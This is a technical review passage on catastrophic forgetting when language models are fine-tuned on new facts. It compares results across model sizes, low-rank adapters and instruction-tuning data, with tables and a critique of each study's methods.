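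*RoCo-ACE* (2026) is more favourable to distillation. It compared several ways of adding knowledge to a model and found that ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA taught the new material well but preserved less of what the model already knew. KORE, which combines extra training examples with constraints, also preserved less than methods in which the model learns from a teacher's judgement of its own answers. Like most of these studies, *RoCo-ACE* measures retention on broad benchmarks. None of them repeats the test on individual facts that the model was shown to know beforehand, so the evidence for the 2 pp loss with self-distillation still comes from a single research group.

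## Results across model sizes, adapters and practical training data

Most of the evidence about the cause of interference comes from fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen 2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. Developers usually fine-tune larger models on more varied data, and many train only a small adapter. Interference could be milder or more severe under those conditions.

### Three models and two sizes

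Kaplan and colleagues repeated their main experiment on Qwen 2.5-7B and on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They report results for the two larger models together, as ranges. The table gives the final percentage accuracy on held-out known facts.

| Model | Known-only control | Known and unknown facts | Loss from control | With self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | 95.8 | 78.0 | 17.8 pp | 90.8 |
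| Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 95–97 | 85–86 | 11–12 pp | about 95 |

The larger models lost about a third less existing knowledge than the small one. Self-distillation also worked slightly better on them, removing about 80% of that loss.

Size made less difference for MaybeKnown facts. Accuracy on these fell from about 63% to 45% in Llama and from 68% to 49% in the larger Qwen model, a drop of 18 to 19 pp. It's unclear whether the starting figures are from before fine-tuning or from the control. The small model lost 21 pp compared with its accuracy before fine-tuning and 17 pp compared with the control, so the larger models did either slightly better or slightly worse.

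These results don't establish a scaling law, a formula fitted to many model sizes that predicts how some quantity changes with size. Only the two Qwen models belong to the same family, and two points can't show the shape of a trend. Llama differs from them in training data and vocabulary as well as size.

Each model also has its own set of known facts. A larger model has learned more facts, so the ones it lacks are probably about more obscure subjects, and its HighlyKnown set may include facts that the small model had only partly learned. The same number of new facts is also a smaller addition to a larger model.

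Kaplan and colleagues report one learning rate for their experiments, but a rate that suits a small model may be too high or too low for a larger one. A fairer comparison would tune the rate for each model size and measure how much existing knowledge is lost when every model has learned the same number of new facts.

The associative-memory model predicts that larger models lose less existing knowledge, because their internal vectors have more dimensions and they are probably more confident about well-known facts. But it can't predict how the overlap between new and known names changes with size, and that change could strengthen or cancel the effect.

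Ye and colleagues' single-category runs suggest the opposite. Compared with training on best-known facts, training on facts the model never answered correctly lowered accuracy on best-known facts nearly twice as much in LLaMA-3-70B as in LLaMA-3-8B. However, part of the loss in both models may come from a lack of practice with known facts. There seems to be no published experiment on models larger than 8B that adds unknown facts to known ones and compares the result with a known-only control.

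### Broader studies of forgetting and size

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, reported that larger models forget more. They fine-tuned four sizes of BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model, on five tasks in sequence, including simplifying text and writing headlines. They then tested the models on MMLU's four-option exam questions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

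| Size of BLOOMZ | Before | After all five tasks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.2 | 23.8 | 3.4 pp |
| 1.7B | 28.7 | 24.5 | 4.2 pp |
| 3B | 30.0 | 24.3 | 5.8 pp |
| 7.1B | 33.1 | 25.6 | 7.5 pp |

Random guessing scores about 25%, and every model ended near that level. The largest model's score fell the most because it started highest, as Luo and colleagues suggest. If all four models lost nearly all of their above-chance performance, the results can't show which size is more vulnerable.

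Earlier training mattered at least as much as size in some of the comparisons. LLaMA-7B fell from 37.3% to 24.1%, while Alpaca-7B, the same model after general instruction tuning (training on many kinds of request and response), fell only from 39.3% to 29.9%. But instruction tuning didn't always help, since BLOOMZ-7.1B lost more than BLOOM-7.1B, the version without it.

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) examines low-rank adapters and measures forgetting by how far a model's predictions have moved from those of the original. This shift follows a power law in the number of weights trained and the number of updates, meaning that doubling either one multiplies the underlying term by a fixed factor. The law doesn't show that larger models forget more, because an adapter for a large model can have fewer weights than an adapter for a small one.

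*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) covers fine-tuning that updates all the weights, and fits separate scaling laws for different domains of text. Forgetting was worse when the new text differed more from the pre-training data, and mixing in some pre-training text helped most in those cases. Neither study tracks individual facts. A model can get worse at predicting general text and still name a particular capital correctly, or start getting that capital wrong without getting worse at general text.

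In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 models of up to 32 billion parameters with the earlier versions that developers had trained further to make them. They tracked individual questions and measured forgetting as the share that a model answered correctly before the extra training and incorrectly afterwards.

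Since the tests are multiple choice, some of these changes are lucky guesses that later fail. Harmon and colleagues estimate that share as

forgetting expected by chance = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

where k is the number of options. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that accuracy on a four-option test falls from 60% to 55%, with 12% of questions changing from right to wrong and 7% from wrong to right. The estimated share of lucky guesses before training is 0.40 / 3 ≈ 13%. Multiplying this by the 45% error rate afterwards gives 6%, so about half of the 12% could be due to chance. The other 6% counts as forgetting.

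Larger models forgot less after instruction tuning, further pre-training on code or mathematics, and training on small sets of worked reasoning. Forgetting showed no clear pattern with size after large-scale reasoning training of instruction-tuned models. Losses after instruction tuning were highest on the Culture and Knowledge question groups, which probably depend more on stored facts than mathematics does.

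These results still don't isolate interference from new facts, because the developers changed many things at once and no control removes unfamiliar facts from their data. Some of the apparent forgetting comes from changes in answer format. Models trained on code sometimes put their answer inside a program, and others gave a number when the test required a letter. The models also sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6, so an answer can change between runs without any training. The correction for guessing covers only part of this effect.

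### Up to 3,000 new facts in an adapter

Pletenev and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts through a low-rank adapter. The adapter had rank 1, the lowest possible, and changed only the feed-forward layers. They trained it for 10 epochs and tested the model on 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. Based on the original model's answers, they classified 2,732 of the tested facts as HighlyKnown, 3,931 as MaybeKnown and 14,373 as Unknown.

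Some runs included one or ten HighlyKnown facts for every new fact. The table gives the reported percentage of facts that fell to a lower category. It isn't clear whether this is a percentage of all questions or only of those the model knew, so the values are useful mainly for comparing runs. The last column gives accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people may answer wrongly because of common false beliefs. The original model scored 38.2%.

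| New facts | No known facts added | One added per new fact | Ten added per new fact | TruthfulQA, none added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 11.8 | 35.9 |
| 10 | 24.5 | 18.1 | 15.8 | 30.5 |
| 50 | 14.8 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 30.6 |
| 100 | 17.2 | 15.1 | 18.1 | 30.4 |
| 500 | 19.5 | 19.1 | 21.3 | 29.0 |
| 3,000 | 23.5 | 20.2 | 14.9 | 29.4 |

Training on ten new facts did more harm to the model's existing knowledge than training on 500, apparently because the model began to repeat a few answers. After training on ten facts, it gave less than half as many different answers as before. The French town of Alençon came up 9,393 times, while the most common answer before training had come up 661 times. With 50 or more new facts, the harm increased with the number of facts.

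Fine-tuning on even a single new fact moved 5.3% of facts down a category. One fact seems unlikely to overwrite so much, so part of this change is probably random variation or a response to the new question format. Adding ten known facts to the training data more than doubled the figure. There was no control trained only on known facts, so it is unclear how much of the change would happen without any new facts.

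Complete losses, in which a HighlyKnown fact became Unknown, are easier to interpret. Of the 2,732 HighlyKnown facts, 5 were lost after the model learned one new fact, 409 (about 15%) after ten new facts, and 314 (about 11%) after 100. After 500 new facts, with one known fact added for each, 802 (29%) were lost.

Pletenev and colleagues recommend mixing in known facts, but the benefit depends on how many are added. Adding one known fact per new fact reduced the share of facts that fell to a lower category in five of the six comparisons. Adding ten increased that share in four of the six. Adding ten also increased the number of facts lost completely in every run with a direct comparison. With 100 new facts, that number rose from 314 to 618. These runs had many more updates, which may themselves have caused harm.

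The good result for 3,000 new facts with ten known facts added to each is misleading because that model learned only 48% of the new facts in the time allowed, compared with 98% for the model trained without added known facts. A model that learns about half as many new facts would probably lose less of its existing knowledge anyway.

The model refused 15% of the questions before the adapter was trained, and none after training on only ten new facts. The guessing explanation predicts this habit of always answering. But refusals stayed near zero in runs with 10, 50 and 100 new facts while the loss of known facts varied considerably, so the habit alone can't determine the size of the loss.

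The wrong answers provide limited evidence about the cause. In the run with 500 new facts and one known fact added for each, the model gave an answer it had learned for one of the new facts in 23% of the complete losses. Of the lost facts, 81% had the same broad type of subject or object as a training fact, but this may not mean that similar facts interfere with each other. Because 500 facts drawn at random cover many such types, the share might be high even if the losses were unrelated to similarity. A comparison with the facts the model kept would show whether they were related.

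### Why TruthfulQA doesn't count lost facts

Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 8 to 9 percentage points in most of these runs without added facts. In this version of the test, the model has to choose the one true statement from four or five options. The drop has several possible causes.

The TruthfulQA score doesn't depend on whether the model knew a fact beforehand. The benchmark also includes tempting false answers by design, so a model can score worse because it has become more likely to choose a popular misconception. Training on short, direct answers may encourage this, especially if it also removes the model's tendency to express doubt.

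The two measures sometimes give conflicting results. When Pletenev and colleagues added ten rewordings of each question to the run with 500 new facts, TruthfulQA accuracy rose from 29.0% to 34.3%, but the share of DBpedia facts that fell to a lower category also rose, from 19.5% to 25.0%. A developer who looked only at TruthfulQA would conclude that the rewordings protected the model's knowledge. In a shorter check on Mistral-7B-Instruct, TruthfulQA accuracy also fell as the number of new facts increased, but here too it may not reflect how much knowledge the model kept.

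### Identifiers for biomedical terms

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, studied facts that someone might realistically want to add to a model. These were the numerical identifiers of terms in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of terms for biological processes, molecular functions and parts of cells. The identifier for "mitochondrion", for example, is GO:0005739. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 400 pairs of terms and identifiers through a rank-64 adapter and withheld another 400.

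The original model knew 43 of the 800 identifiers, 22 in the training set and 21 in the withheld set. During 20 epochs of training, 24 of the 43 (56%) changed from correct to incorrect at least once. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi recorded the first wrong answer after any epoch, even if the model later answered correctly again, so 56% is not the share of facts the model had lost by the end.

Repeated testing makes such a failure more likely. If a fact had an independent 4% chance of failing each test, its chance of failing at least one of 20 would be

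1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56

This shows that a figure of 56% is compatible with a much smaller loss at any one time, but it isn't an estimate of the true failure rate, because results from successive epochs aren't independent. The test is also strict, since a single wrong digit makes an identifier incorrect.

At any point in training, a fact that the model still had right was about a tenth as likely to go wrong if it was in the training set as if it was not (hazard ratio 0.10, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.32). The estimate is imprecise because the two groups had only 22 and 21 facts. The lower risk is unsurprising, since training corrects the model whenever it gets a training-set fact wrong.

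A developer can protect an important fact by including it in the training data, but can't do this for everything the model knows, and the included facts may not protect the rest. About 95% of the identifiers in the training set were new to the model, and the few known ones didn't prevent failures on known identifiers that were withheld.

The study also tested whether the strength of the original model's knowledge of an identifier affected that identifier's chance of failing. The hazard ratio was 0.86, with an interval from 0.16 to 4.65. Firmer knowledge might therefore have offered considerable protection or none, and 43 facts are too few to tell. The result doesn't conflict with larger experiments in which MaybeKnown facts were more fragile.

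### Instruction tuning on Alpaca

Developers often fine-tune a model to follow instructions without intending to teach it facts. Kaplan and colleagues studied this case by training Qwen 2.5-1.5B for five epochs on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of varied instructions and responses. They used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to identify examples that contained facts and turn those facts into short questions. They then used SliCK to select the facts that the original Qwen model knew well.

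The table shows accuracy on these questions in percent, after ordinary fine-tuning and with the two remedies from the main experiments.

| Epochs completed | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation | Attention layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 81.7 |
| 1 | 82.1 | 81.7 | 85.6 |
| 2 | 84.3 | 83.4 | 85.2 |
| 3 | 86.9 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| 4 | 80.3 | 84.3 | 84.7 |
| 5 | 79.5 | 85.2 | 86.0 |

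With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose by almost 5 percentage points and then fell by 7.4. This resembles the earlier pattern in which a model first learns to answer questions and later loses facts. However, the test has only 229 questions. The fall from the peak was 17 questions, and the final model answered only 6 fewer correctly than the original.

Measuring a fall from the highest point also tends to exaggerate it, because chance partly determines which epoch scores highest. Kaplan and colleagues use the 86.9% peak as the baseline for all three runs and report final losses of 1.7 pp with self-distillation and 0.9 pp with attention-only training. Neither of those two runs had reached 86.9%, and neither declined overall, since both ended at their own highest accuracy, about 3 to 4 pp above their starting points.

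The remedies didn't prevent the model from learning to follow instructions. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's responses with reference answers, the original model won 38.8% of comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win. After four epochs, the score was 50.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 52.3% with self-distillation and 47.2% with attention-only training. The test used 200 instructions, and the original model's score varied by 2 percentage points between runs, so the advantage of self-distillation over ordinary fine-tuning may be due to chance.

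Kaplan and colleagues chose the fourth epoch because the fully trained models produced their best responses then, but accuracy on known facts had already fallen from 86.9% to 80.3%, so early stopping would not have avoided the loss. The best epoch for instruction following can therefore be a poor one for retaining facts, although a single run of this size can't show how often that happens.

The experiment doesn't establish that new facts caused the decline, because it had no run with the factual examples removed. The longer responses in Alpaca might also have changed how the model answers short questions. The test questions seem to come from the training examples. If so, training may have reinforced some of the known facts, and knowledge that Alpaca never mentions could have suffered more.

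### Ordinary fine-tuning and frontier models

These results suggest that the large losses in controlled experiments are a poor estimate of the losses from ordinary fine-tuning. Those experiments deliberately train the model on thousands of unknown facts until it has learned nearly all of them. Instruction tuning on Alpaca led to a much smaller net loss, and Harmon and colleagues found little forgetting in models trained on small sets of reasoning examples. A company adding thousands of product names or medical codes to a model would be closer to the controlled experiments, particularly if it trained until the model recalled them reliably.

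Models fine-tuned with adapters still need to be checked for lost knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost known facts with both rank-1 and rank-64 adapters, and adapters only modestly reduced the loss in the small Qwen model.

No one appears to have published a measurement of this kind for a current frontier model. The existing results can't be reliably extrapolated, because the loss was smaller at 7B and 8B than at 1.5B in one study but larger at 70B than at 8B in another. Frontier models also know many more facts, so the facts they don't know are likely to be more obscure or more recent than those in these experiments. The basic test requires only a model's answers before and after training, so outside researchers could run it without the weights on any frontier model whose developer offers fine-tuning.
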